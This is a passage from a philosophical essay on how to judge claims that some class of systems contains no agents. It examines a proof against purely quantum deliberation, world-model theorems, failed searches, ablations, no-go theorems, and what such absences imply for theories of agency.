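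Adlam and colleagues allow for this, since they call the design of better circuits an open problem. They also say that an agent must be able to choose reliably, and that this ability doesn't guarantee success every time. By that standard, the proof from linearity does not rule out an agent with many copies. They could reply that the qubits counting the results are in effect a measuring device, which gives the agent a classical part. But a few dozen isolated qubits need not decohere, and the counting circuit uses only the basis containing the target state, which their own circuits also use. The shortage of copies is a greater obstacle to a purely quantum agent than linearity is.

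### Imperfect copies

Although the no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies of an unknown state, it allows approximate ones. The best machine that treats every state equally can turn one qubit into M copies, each with a fidelity to the original of

(2M + 1)/(3M)

Each copy has a fidelity of 5/6 when there are two copies, 7/9 when there are three and 0.7 when there are ten, and the fidelity approaches 2/3 as the number of copies grows. An agent that weighs k actions needs k copies for testing and one to act on, so considering more actions makes each test less accurate. Adlam and colleagues point out that an agent could keep its original qubit and use a random state as the "copy", and the two would still have an average fidelity of 3/4.

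Other cloning methods do not help. One sometimes produces perfect copies, but the agent has to make a measurement to find out whether it has succeeded, and a purely quantum agent cannot make a measurement with a definite outcome. Another is tailored to a known set of states and produces perfect copies only if those states are all distinguishable from one another.

The poor quality of the clones turned out to matter less than expected. The four circuits performed as follows on the 26 test states:

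| Actions the circuit tests | Average fidelity with perfect copies | Average fidelity with clones of one original |
|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Do nothing and flip | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Do nothing, flip and a Hadamard operation | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Do nothing and three half-turns about tilted axes | 0.659 | 0.658 |

A Hadamard operation turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. The averages barely change because the clones are entangled and the circuits use the correlations between them. Adlam and colleagues do not count this as deliberation, because the agent no longer has separate world-models to compare.

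The averages also hide a difference in how the results depend on the state. With perfect copies, the circuit that tests doing nothing and flipping reached between 1/2 and 1, depending on the state. With clones, it reached exactly 2/3 for every state, including |0⟩, where doing nothing would have been perfect. An agent that gets the same result in every situation is making little use of what it has learned about its situation. The circuit that tests only flipping did just as well on average, even though Adlam and colleagues call it a "proto-agent" because it does not compare two options.

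### When the agent knows the basis

The same two-action circuit works perfectly if every state in the environment is |0⟩ or |1⟩ and the circuit is designed for this. If the state is |1⟩, doing nothing gives |1⟩ and flipping gives |0⟩, so the tested qubits are in the state |10⟩, and the agent flips the third copy, giving a fidelity of 1. If the state is |0⟩, the tested qubits are in the state |01⟩ and the agent correctly does nothing. The agent also doesn't need a supply of copies, because it can clone states from a known basis. Adlam and colleagues accept that the agent then meets all three conditions.

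They call this the classical limit of quantum agency, but the circuit's evolution is still unitary, with no decoherence or collapse inside it. What matters most in their constraint is therefore that the basis is unknown. A program on a quantum computer could deliberate without any collapse if its users supplied inputs in the basis it was designed for. Adlam and colleagues would say that the users were providing a classical resource. That is reasonable, but it makes the result narrower than their paper's title suggests. They have shown that perfect copying for deliberation needs a known basis, which leaves open how much of the agent itself can be quantum.

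Adlam and colleagues use this result to challenge quantum theories of the mind. One such theory, proposed by the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose, holds that consciousness involves quantum computation in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Adlam and colleagues argue that if the microtubules lack information about the basis in which the brain's classical signals arrive, they cannot copy those signals to deliberate. If the microtubules have that information and process the signals in that basis, deliberation is classical and the quantum computation seems redundant. The theory could still locate consciousness in the quantum process and agency elsewhere, but then it would have to explain how the two interact.

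Adlam and colleagues go too far when they generalise this to all quantum agents, claiming that an agent that knows the basis is "not meaningfully different" from a classical agent. In *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* (2021), an agent responds to stimuli with actions, and for some strategies its quantum memory can be far smaller than the best classical agent's. The quantum part is not redundant if it lets a system carry out a strategy that would otherwise need much more memory. But needing less memory to keep track of its past doesn't show that the agent compares alternative actions.

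### The lookup table

A critic could also reject the conditions. Self-maintenance theories do not require an agent to imagine alternatives, and a thermostat meets Russell and Norvig's definition without imagining any. Adlam and colleagues accept that other fields may need other concepts of agency. They chose theirs because it resembles human decision-making, which quantum theories of free will are supposed to explain. This is a good reason to study deliberation, but it means the proof shows only that a purely quantum system lacks that kind of agency.

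Even for behaviour that looks deliberate, a system might not need to model anything. It could use a lookup table, which lists the best action for every situation. Adlam and colleagues reply that this would be infeasible in a complex environment. Suppose that a system can make 8 different observations at each step and that the best action depends on the last 20. The table would need

8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸ entries

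Checking every entry in the table would take more than 36 years at a billion entries per second. A world-model can be much smaller because it stores general facts, such as that rain makes walking less pleasant, and the system can work out their consequences as needed. The system can also use it for a goal nobody had in mind when the table was written.

This is a strong practical argument, but the proof relies on a world-model being necessary for agency. In a simple environment with 8 observations and a memory of two steps, the table would have only 64 entries. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between using stored rules and modelling is one of degree in classical systems. They think it becomes sharp in quantum systems, because a fixed calculation on a single state needs no copying and can be purely quantum. So a purely quantum system could carry out a fixed rule but, according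 to the proof, could not compare several actions before choosing one.

### When capable agents must contain a world-model

Adlam and colleagues cite two mathematical results to support their conditions. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, or a model of what causes what. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment.

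The 2025 theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goals can combine up to n subgoals, such as reaching several places in order. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, someone who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ with

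|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is 1/2 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true probability. With 1,001 subgoals, it is within about 0.024.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For instance, the goals could be for an action to succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or more than 30 times. A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. By varying this threshold and seeing where the agent's choice switches, we can estimate how often the action succeeds. The agent's choices therefore contain information about its environment even if its designers never gave it an explicit model.

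Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that general agents perform better on some tasks than others, and seeks guarantees for individual transitions instead of the whole environment.

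These results give only limited support to the conditions for deliberation. Richens and colleagues prove that the theorem does not extend to agents whose goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent always acts optimally, its choices can be compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1. The quantum agent that tries to put a qubit into the state |0⟩ with one action has this kind of goal, so in a classical environment the theorem would not require it to have a world-model.

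The theorem also applies to any sufficiently capable agent, however it works, so a lookup table large enough to meet the performance requirement would "contain" a world-model in this sense without deliberating. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Adlam and colleagues' argument requires the agent to copy the model and compare actions, which neither theorem implies. The assumption of a fully visible environment also fails for an agent surrounded by unknown quantum states.

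### Records and evolution

The proof is recent and has received little published discussion. *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?* (Ghose, 2026) accepts it and applies similar reasoning to evolution. Darwinian evolution needs stable records such as genes, a way to copy them with occasional changes, and an irreversible process that removes some of the copies. Ghose argues that copying and deleting are possible only relative to a preferred basis, so evolution could not begin in a purely quantum world either.

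Ghose adopts the proof's conclusion without examining the argument about choice, so Ghose's agreement does not independently support the proof. But if Ghose is right, the problem extends beyond deliberation. A purely quantum world could not produce a bacterium by natural selection, and Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent without requiring it to deliberate. Someone could still build a simple quantum agent in a world that already had a preferred basis.

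### Quantum agents that meet weaker conditions

Galiautdinov (2025), in *Quantum deliberating machines*, proposes a device that seems to do what Adlam and colleagues say is impossible. A control qubit puts the machine into a superposition of two courses of action. A memory qubit records which course belongs to each part of the superposition, and a "policy" qubit changes in response to the memory and influences later rounds. Galiautdinov acknowledges the no-cloning theorem and stays within it, because the memory copies only the label 0 or 1 in a known basis, not the full quantum state.

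The machine commits to one course of action when someone measures the control qubit. Measurement involves collapse, which a purely quantum system doesn't have, so the machine no longer satisfies the constraint. In the simplest version, the measurement also selects each course with a probability set at the start, regardless of how well that course turned out. The machine keeps its alternatives open but doesn't use their consequences to choose the better one, so it doesn't meet the conditions for deliberation even with the measurement.

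Researchers have built simpler agents on real quantum computers. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, built three agents that meet Russell and Norvig's definition out of reversible quantum circuits:

- The reflex agent measures a qubit and switches a two-state device on or off according to the result.
- The guessing agent uses the result of one measurement to predict the result of another.
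- The betting agent uses an earlier result to decide how much of its money to stake on a later one.

The experiment required the agents to be quantum. In the physicist Eugene Wigner's thought experiment, a friend in a sealed laboratory measures a quantum system and sees a definite result, while Wigner, outside, describes the friend and the system as a superposition. In the version that Laux and Cavalcanti used, an outside observer sometimes asks the friend for the result and sometimes reverses the friend's measurement. If every observed result is an absolute fact, and free choices are correlated only with events in their future, a certain combination of measurements cannot exceed 0. Quantum theory allows it to reach 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. In simulations without noise, the circuits reached this maximum apart from statistical fluctuations, and on an IBM quantum computer all the agents produced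 values above 0.

These agents do not contradict the proof. The betting agent comes closest to deliberating, but the experimenters worked out in advance how much it should bet after each result, and the circuit only carries out that policy. The agent has a small lookup table instead of a world-model, and it stores its results in a basis the designers chose.

The long-term aim of this research is to put a human-level artificial intelligence, running on a quantum computer, in the friend's position. The proof does not rule this out, because the program could copy and compare information in the computer's own basis. If the program deliberates correctly when its measurement gives 0 and when it gives 1, then by linearity it will do both in superposition when the result is undetermined. Someone who looks at each part of the superposition separately will find a successful deliberation, but someone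 who insists that an agent must end up choosing a single action will not find a successful deliberation in the superposition as a whole. This disagreement is partly about what quantum theory describes, and the proof does not settle it.

Other definitions would allow even a single particle to be an agent. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in a way that informs its later interactions with it. Modelling can be as simple as sorting inputs into categories. They think this requires some internal structure and more than one degree of freedom (an independent way in which a system's state can vary). An electron has a position and a spin, so they accept that it could in principle count as an agent if it used these properties to categorise its interactions.

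Barzegar and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive. Their definition avoids the main obstacle in the proof, because a system can respond to one input without copying it to compare several actions. But they do not describe how an electron would physically sort its interactions into categories and then use those categories. To show that an isolated electron is an agent even in this weak sense, they would have to specify what counts as a category when the electron has no preferred basis, and how its later behaviour differs from that of an electron merely responding to a force.

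## How strong the evidence for an absence is

No one has explained how an electron could categorise its interactions. This is a reason to doubt that it can, but a weak one, because someone may still find an explanation. A claim that no system of a certain kind is an agent needs stronger evidence, whether from a failed search, an ablation or an impossibility proof.

### What a failed search shows

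Geologists often have to decide what to conclude when they look for traces of an event and find none. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* uses "Probabilistic View" for the idea that a failure to find evidence counts against a hypothesis when we would strongly expect to find some if it were true.

Bayes' rule shows how much it counts. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the class contains an agent, and let s be the probability that the search would find an agent if the class contained one. If the search never mistakes anything else for an agent, then

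P(agent exists | search failed) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose p is 0.5. If s is 0.2, a failed search lowers the probability only to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, so the investigator learns very little. If s is 0.95, the probability falls to 0.025 ÷ 0.525, or 0.05. An investigator who was 90% sure at the start that the class contained an agent would still put the probability at 0.31 after the same failed search. The failure divides the odds by 20 for both investigators, so they agree on the strength of the evidence even though they disagree about the conclusion.

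In a small class, s is easy to work out. If exactly one system out of 100 is an agent, and an investigator tests 95 of them at random with a reliable test, s is 0.95. Testing all 100 raises s to 1, so finding no agent would then show that there is none. Beer's count was similarly complete, covering every possible immediate surrounding of a glider. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents report no burglaries, we can be more confident that there were none than if only 10% of residents had responded.

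Most classes are too large for this. At the rate at which random search found robust moving patterns in Lenia, an investigator who tried 1,000 random settings would have had about a 16% chance (s) of finding one. A failure would have lowered a probability of 0.5 that such patterns exist only to 0.46. Raising s to 0.95 would have taken about 17,500 settings. But we can calculate this only because Hamon and colleagues did find such patterns. Someone whose search has failed doesn't know how common agents are in the class, or whether the search could have recognised one.

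### Positive controls

In 1939 the astronomer Arthur Eddington described a scientist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. More fishing with the same net would not reveal the mistake, but the scientist could discover it by putting one-inch fish into the water and checking whether the net caught them.

The one-inch fish are a positive control. In a search for agency, the equivalent is a system that investigators already accept as an agent under the stated conditions. Medical researchers face a similar problem when no one in a drug trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

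A search for agents can miss one by never reaching it or by reaching it and not recognising it. Investigators can check recognition by mixing known agents in with the systems they test. They can check reach by running the search on another class known to contain agents. A search might pass one check and fail the other, so the rate at which it recognises known agents is only an upper limit on s.

A few controls are not enough to show that a test is reliable. If a test detects five out of five independent controls, we can be 95% confident only that it detects at least 55% of agents like them. To be 95% confident that it detects at least 95%, we would need it to detect 59 out of 59. Even then, the result applies only to agents that resemble the controls. A test that detects swimming bacteria by their movement toward sugar could miss an agent that stays in one place.

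The control must also face the same conditions as the systems being tested. Kagan and colleagues give the example of the best poker player at the table losing because of bad cards. Similarly, a system could have the capacity for agency but no opportunity to use it during a test. If a known agent also fails in the same environment, the environment may be the reason for the failure.

Testing more systems does not correct a flaw in the test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the test cannot recognise any agent in the class. Then s, the probability of finding an agent if the class contains one, cannot rise above 0.7. If the initial probability that the class contains an agent is 0.5, failure to find one cannot lower it below about 0.23. Investigators would learn more from one good control, which checks whether the test can recognise an agent, than from another thousand tests.

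Brewer objects that the Probabilistic View does not fit how scientists who study the distant past reason, because they rarely have a high chance of finding evidence. He proposes a "Pragmatic View", in which treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence can be reasonable because it helps scientists investigate related assumptions. In a search for agency, one might provisionally accept that a class has no agents and then examine the assumption that the test would have detected one. This is a good reason to continue an inquiry, but it doesn't make the absence more probable.

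### Zero successes in n runs

Investigators often run one program many times and report that it never met the conditions. Let π be the probability that a single run succeeds. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n fail is (1 − π)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, which deals with small medical trials, sets this probability equal to a chosen error rate to find an upper bound on π. With an error rate of 5%, the bound is

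1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons approximate this limit as 3/n when n is above 30.

| Failures without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
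| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A program that succeeds almost half the time could still fail five times in a row. McFadzean ran each of his four main ablations on five seeds, so the runs alone cannot rule out that some of the altered programs would often work.

The bound covers only runs that the experimenter draws in the same way. If she changes only the seed, it applies to other seeds with the same program, language model, prompts and environment, but not to other programs. To draw conclusions about a class of programs, she would have to sample programs at random from that class, and n would be the number of programs, not the number of runs. A bound of 3% would still allow 30,000 agents in a class of a million. It would also be more than 170 times the rate at which random search found robust moving patterns in Lenia.

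Runs that share a memory may not be independent. In the extreme case, the first run determines all the others, so 100 failures count as one and the bound is 95%. Other assumptions can fail too. In a mailing-list discussion of reliability testing, Bishop (2015) suggested a worst-case calculation that sets the bound to 100% if its assumptions are wrong. If there is a 10% chance of that, the 3% bound for 100 runs becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 13%.

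A Bayesian can instead start with a probability for each possible success rate and update on the failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting estimates. After five failures, for example, someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely would give the next run a 1/7 chance of success, while someone who began with the Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, would give it a 1/12 chance. Neither could ever conclude that the success rate is exactly zero, because both gave that value no probability at the start. To distinguish absence from rarity, an investigator must give absence some initial probability, as the earlier calculation did by setting p to 0.5.

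### Ablation and necessity

An experimenter who sees a program fail once she has removed a component may be tempted to conclude that every agent needs that component:

∀x (A(x) → K(x))

where K(x) means that x has the component. The altered program is one system that lacks the component and isn't an agent, which fits the general claim but barely tests it. The same result would be expected if this design depended on the component and many others didn't.

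Philosophers call a function multiply realisable when different mechanisms can perform it. For example, a petrol engine needs spark plugs to ignite its fuel, but a diesel engine ignites its fuel by compressing air. Finding food is also multiply realisable. A bacterium that depends on its receptors to find food might fail without them, but Egbert and colleagues' simulated cell finds food with no receptors. An experimenter who worked only with the first kind of cell could remove its receptors thousands of times without discovering the second kind.

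Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because another component may do the same job. A person can survive losing one kidney but not both, so removing only one at a time would wrongly suggest that kidneys are unnecessary. Experimenters can detect redundancy by removing components together, though the number of combinations grows quickly. With four components, there are four ways to remove just one, but 15 ways to remove one or more.

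Compensation is slower. Someone who loses the use of her right hand may be unable to write the next day but learn to write well with her left hand within a year. An experimenter should therefore test a system immediately after removing a component, to see what the system was relying on, and again once it has had time to adapt, to see whether it can do without the component. *E. coli* retains some chemotaxis after researchers remove most of its signalling pathway. This could involve redundancy or compensation, and measurements at a single time may not distinguish them.

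An ablation may also cause a failure by damaging something other than the removed component. If the system recovers when the experimenter puts the component back, permanent damage is less likely. She can also make a sham change, such as replacing part of a prompt with equally long but irrelevant text, and then restore the original. If the sham change alone causes the failure, the content of the removed text may not have mattered.

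Removing a component from one design can't show that the component is necessary in general. Researchers could remove it from many independently built systems and apply the bound for zero successes to the number of designs. If 20 designs drawn at random from a class all failed without the component, then at most about 14% of the designs in that class could do without it, at 95% confidence. Alternatively, researchers could replace ablation with an impossibility proof, showing that any possible design would need the component.

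### What a proof rules out

The conclusion of a valid proof can be false only if a premise is false. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, analyses what physicists can conclude from proofs that something is impossible. Such a proof combines a goal with physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and a framework, such as a particular theory or model. Sometimes it also relies on well-established background assumptions. The proof shows that these elements contradict one another, so at least one must be rejected, but it does not determine which.

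Dardashti's main example begins with a 1960s project in particle physics. In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. External symmetries involve space and time, such as moving an experiment to another place. Internal symmetries involve changes between kinds of particle, such as treating a proton as a neutron. Physicists wanted to combine the two kinds of symmetry so that they depended on each other, partly to explain why the proton and the neutron have slightly different masses.

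William McGlinn published a proof against this in 1964, and Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh generalised it in 1965. In 1967, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved a stronger theorem with five explicit conditions, and most physicists gave up the project. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups working on other problems found a way to combine the symmetries, which is now called supersymmetry. None of their original papers mentioned the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had also assumed ordinary Lie algebras, without listing this among their five conditions, and the three groups had used graded Lie algebras, which are more general. The theorem had seemed to exclude even the possibility of supersymmetry, though experiments have not confirmed that nature is supersymmetric.

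John von Neumann's 1932 proof about "hidden variables" has a similar history. Hidden variables would be additional properties that complete the quantum description of a system. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of von Neumann's assumptions amounted to what he was trying to prove. Physicists were still calling the proof decisive in 1963, and John Bell published an influential criticism of it in 1966. Some philosophers have since defended a more modest reading of the proof. The disagreement has mainly been about what the proof implies rather than its algebra.

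For the proof about quantum agency, the goal is a purely quantum system that deliberates. Adlam and colleagues give up the goal, but there are other options:

- A critic could give up the assumption that the system has no preferred basis. This leaves the theorem true but moves the discussion to systems outside the class C.
- A critic could reject the requirement that an agent compare separate copies of its world-model. This changes the conditions A, so the proof no longer concerns the same kind of agency.
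- A critic could look for a different mathematical representation of deliberation. If one worked, a system might satisfy both C and the intended conditions, and the proof would have failed to show what it was supposed to show.

Only the last option challenges the absence itself. The others limit its importance.

Dardashti also points out that ruling out one goal does not rule out a less demanding one. For example, a quantum agent with many copies cannot always choose perfectly but can often choose well. The purpose of the inquiry matters too. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that Bell's results restrict certain explanations of quantum physics but do not show that engineers cannot build a classical device that reproduces the same statistics. Similarly, Adlam and colleagues' proof matters more to someone with a quantum theory of the mind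 than to an engineer who can choose the basis for a quantum computer's inputs.

If a valid proof of an absence has five independent premises, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The absence is at least that probable, since it could still hold if a premise were false. The calculation should include any unstated mathematical assumptions, which are the hardest to assign a probability, but not definitions of C, which are stipulations.

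Dardashti advises treating impossibility theorems at first as guides to what to try next. An impossibility becomes more credible after people have tried and failed to replace the theorem's weakest premises. The quantum proof is too recent to have much support of this kind.

### Tests of necessary conditions

Kagan and colleagues' condition, a rule that changes with experience, can exclude a system but cannot confirm that it is an agent, as the adaptive memristor illustrates. The logic is the same for any necessary condition N:

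A → N implies ¬N → ¬A, but not N → A

Meeting the condition can still be evidence that a system is an agent. If half of all non-agents meet it, a system with a 50% chance of being an agent before the test would have a 67% chance after passing. Meeting further necessary conditions could raise the chance more, but it would prove that the system is an agent only if the conditions were jointly sufficient.

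A negative result depends on a sensitive test. An experimenter who watches a system for an hour cannot rule out that its rule changes over a month. Kagan and colleagues also classify a system by the most complex kind of processing it contains, so the experimenter has to show that none of its parts has a rule of the required kind, which is another claim of absence. For a simple thermostat she can settle this by examining the wiring, but for a brain or a large neural network she may need positive controls again.

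A researcher must also be clear about which system failed. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to objects they are not aware of seeing. Kagan and colleagues suggest that some of these responses may follow a fixed rule. If so, the pathway behind those responses, considered by itself, fails Kagan and colleagues' condition for agency, but the patients may still have agency.

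### What a simulation can add

Thought experiments such as Frankfurt's spider are supposed to make a consequence obvious, but nobody could work out in their head how each of 16 million surroundings would affect a glider. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) suggests that simulations can play the same role as thought experiments when the consequences follow from the premises but are hard to see. The computer derives the consequences, but researchers still have to work out why they follow.

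A simulation can refute a claim that something is impossible. If someone argues that no cell could find food without sensing it, a simulated cell that does so shows that the argument is missing a premise. A simulation that produces no agent is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these premises, with these settings and starting conditions, did not produce one. The cause might be the theory, a programming mistake or a simplification made to save time. To find out which, researchers need to vary the premises and explain the failure.

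A simulation can also either belong to the class or represent its members. A glider is a pattern in a cellular automaton, so watching one directly tests a claim about such patterns. A simulated bacterium represents real bacteria, so a conclusion about them depends on how closely the model resembles them.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, think that simulations are better than thought experiments for some philosophical purposes. One advantage for a claim of absence is that a programmer must specify every rule, so a critic can change one and run the program again. But El Skaf and Stuart, in *Thought Experiments and Models*, cite earlier work that calls the two "functionally, but not epistemically, substitutable" in some cases, meaning that they can do the same job but may not justify a belief in the same way. Someone who accepts a simulated result also has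 to trust the code.

### A checklist for a claimed absence

A reader can use the following steps, in order, to check a claim that some class contains no agents. A serious problem at an early step can make the later steps irrelevant.

1. Find the constraints, the conditions for agency and the boundary of the system. If the investigators changed any of these after seeing the results, they need to run a new test.
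2. Check that the condition that the systems failed is necessary for agency, and according to which theory.
3. Look for something outside the class that meets all the conditions. If nothing does, the conditions may be contradictory or too strict. Adlam and colleagues' proof passes this step, because their circuit meets the conditions when it knows the basis.
4. For a search, find out how many known agents the same method detected, and how closely they resembled the agents that might exist in the class.
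5. Identify what the experimenters varied. If they changed only the seed, n counts runs of one program, and those runs still have to be independent.
6. For an ablation, ask whether putting the component back restored agency, and whether anyone has tried a different design that never had it.
7. For a proof, list the premises, including any in the mathematics that its authors did not state, and find out whether anyone has tried to do without them.
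8. If the evidence comes from a simulation, decide whether the simulated system belongs to the class or only represents it.
9. Rewrite the conclusion so that it covers only what the evidence covers. "No program of this kind can be an agent" may have to become "this program did not meet these conditions in 100 runs with this language model".

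## Which theories of agency an absence would count against

Suppose a claimed absence passes all of these checks. For example, someone might prove that no pattern in the Game of Life that fits in a ten-by-ten square regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that helps to keep it going. A theorist who expected to find an agent among those patterns has four options:

- **Loosen the constraint.** Larger patterns might qualify, or patterns in Lenia, so she keeps her definition and looks there.
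- **Weaken the conditions.** If an agent only has to persist, the glider is an agent after all.
- **Accept that agency needs more than she thought.** Perhaps a system can regulate itself only if something in it runs down before it dies, like the catalyst in the simulated cell.
- **Conclude that the concept of agency picks out nothing.** This would be rash here, because bacteria still seem to meet the conditions. It becomes a serious option only if the systems that fail include people and other animals, from which we got the concept.

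### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction O from a theory T, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions H₁ to Hₙ, such as assumptions about how her instruments work. If the prediction fails, logic tells her only that something in the whole set is false:

(T ∧ H₁ ∧ … ∧ Hₙ) → O, so ¬O → ¬(T ∧ H₁ ∧ … ∧ Hₙ)

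The theory that agents are self-maintaining systems predicts an agent in a ten-by-ten square only if the theorist also assumes that the square has enough room for one and that the proof uses "regulate" in the sense she intended. She had little evidence that the square was big enough, so she should give up that assumption before she gives up the theory.

Duhem thought scientists must rely on good sense to decide what to give up. A theorist can sensibly weaken her conditions if she has a reason that doesn't depend on the failed search. Steward, for instance, drops Davidson's requirement that agents ascribe beliefs to others, because people seem to recognise agency without it. The weaker conditions should still exclude clear non-agents and yield predictions that could fail.

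Weakening a theory's conditions is a rescue when the only purpose is to let a favoured system pass. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes a range of concepts set out by the philosopher Samir Okasha. In the weakest, an agent is any source of action whose motive force is internal. In the strongest, an action must express a prior mental intention, and those in between involve some kind of norm. A theorist who adopts the weakest concept so that the glider counts as an agent will also have to count a wind-up toy as one. The Axionic lab's promise not to redefine its conditions after a failure prevents such rescues, but it would also prevent a justified correction. A better rule is to allow the change and then test the new conditions on systems that did not prompt it.

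### What each family of theories risks

An absence hurts a theory if the theory, together with well-supported assumptions, implies that some of the tested systems are agents. The five families therefore have different things to fear:

| Family | Absence that would hurt it | Absence that would not | Absence it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | No living cell regulates its exchanges so as to maintain itself | No bacterium has a world-model | Clocks, planets and gases |
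| Interpretation | Treating people as having goals never improves predictions | No metabolism in a Go program | Falling stones, which physics predicts better |
| Causal adaptation | Animals never change their behaviour when its effects change | No metabolism in a learning robot | Thermostats with fixed rules |
| Deliberation | People never compare the consequences of their options | No deliberation in a bacterium | Systems that only look up a stored response |
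| Acting for reasons | People's reasons never cause what they do | No reasons in a spider, if the theory covers only intentional action | Chatbots whose explanations have no influence on their answers |

Self-maintenance theories depend heavily on biology, and they would lose their clearest examples if biologists found that metabolism never steers any cell's behaviour. These theories can also become too hard to refute. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If stability were enough for agency, agents would be almost everywhere, and it would be hard to find an absence that counted against the theory.

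An absence of agency also can't count against interpretation theories that accept any goal that fits a system's behavior, because some goal always fits. It can count against an interpretation theory only if, according to that theory, a goal predicts the behavior better than a rule does.

The proof about quantum systems does not count against deliberation theories, since nobody had good evidence that an isolated quantum system deliberates. It does count against holding such a theory together with the claim that human agency is purely quantum, but a theorist can drop that claim and keep the theory.

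Theories about reasons face the most serious threat, because some sceptics think the absence that would count against them has already been found. They argue that neural and biochemical activity produces all behaviour, so mental states cause none of it. If so, nobody acts for reasons in the sense the theory requires. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, replies that what a brain state means to an animal can itself be a cause. The same meaning can take different physical forms at different times, and Potter argues that behaviour depends mainly on the meaning rather than the physical details.

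*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) predicts that a large class of AI systems lack agency, arguing that systems based on optimisation cannot respond to norms, however much they seem to. A functionalist, who judges agency by what a system does, would object that a program is an agent if it behaves exactly like one. The paper answers that a recording of courtroom testimony can contain the same words a witness spoke without being governed by the norms of testimony. It adds that programs stop resembling agents in unfamiliar situations, under adversarial pressure and when objectives conflict. This evidence is less useful than it looks, because people also fail under pressure, and if a program stopped failing, the argument about the recording would still imply that it was not an agent.

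### The claim that agency is not computational

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the broadest prediction that agency will be absent. They claim that all organisms are agents and that no algorithm or machine is, whatever its size. They give two main arguments.

Jaeger and colleagues' first argument concerns relevance. An organism lives in a "large world", where indefinitely many things might matter, and must pick out what matters before it can solve any problem. An algorithm works in a "small world" whose categories someone has already defined. If we search for the relevant features, we first have to decide what to search through, which is another problem of relevance, and so on without end. They conclude that organisms must do something no algorithm can fully capture, though they accept that a program can imitate parts of it.

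The regress is a problem for any system that has to work out what is relevant from nothing, but organisms don't have to. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe a bacterium's responses as evolved habits with very little flexibility. If inherited habits can stop the regress in a bacterium, it is unclear why built-in rules could not stop it in a program. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that meets food and poison in the same place. Egbert and colleagues' simulated cell handled a similar situation without a list of relevant features, because everything around it affected one metabolism.

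Jaeger and colleagues can reply that the bacterium's goals are its own, since it dies if it fails to meet them, whereas a programmer imposes a program's goals from outside. This difference is more promising, but it concerns where goals come from, and nothing in the argument shows that a process with its own goals must be uncomputable. Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The comparison is suggestive, but the theorem is about proofs and does not imply that a cell does something a computer can't calculate.

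Their other argument relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that organisms are "closed to efficient causation". An efficient cause is whatever carries out a change, as an enzyme carries out a reaction. In an organism, other parts of the organism produce each of these causes. Rosen expressed this as

B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = B(f)

where A is the food, f is the machinery that turns it into the metabolic network B, and Φ is the process that repairs f. The last equation closes the circle by letting B produce Φ. Rosen claimed to prove that no computable model of such a system exists.

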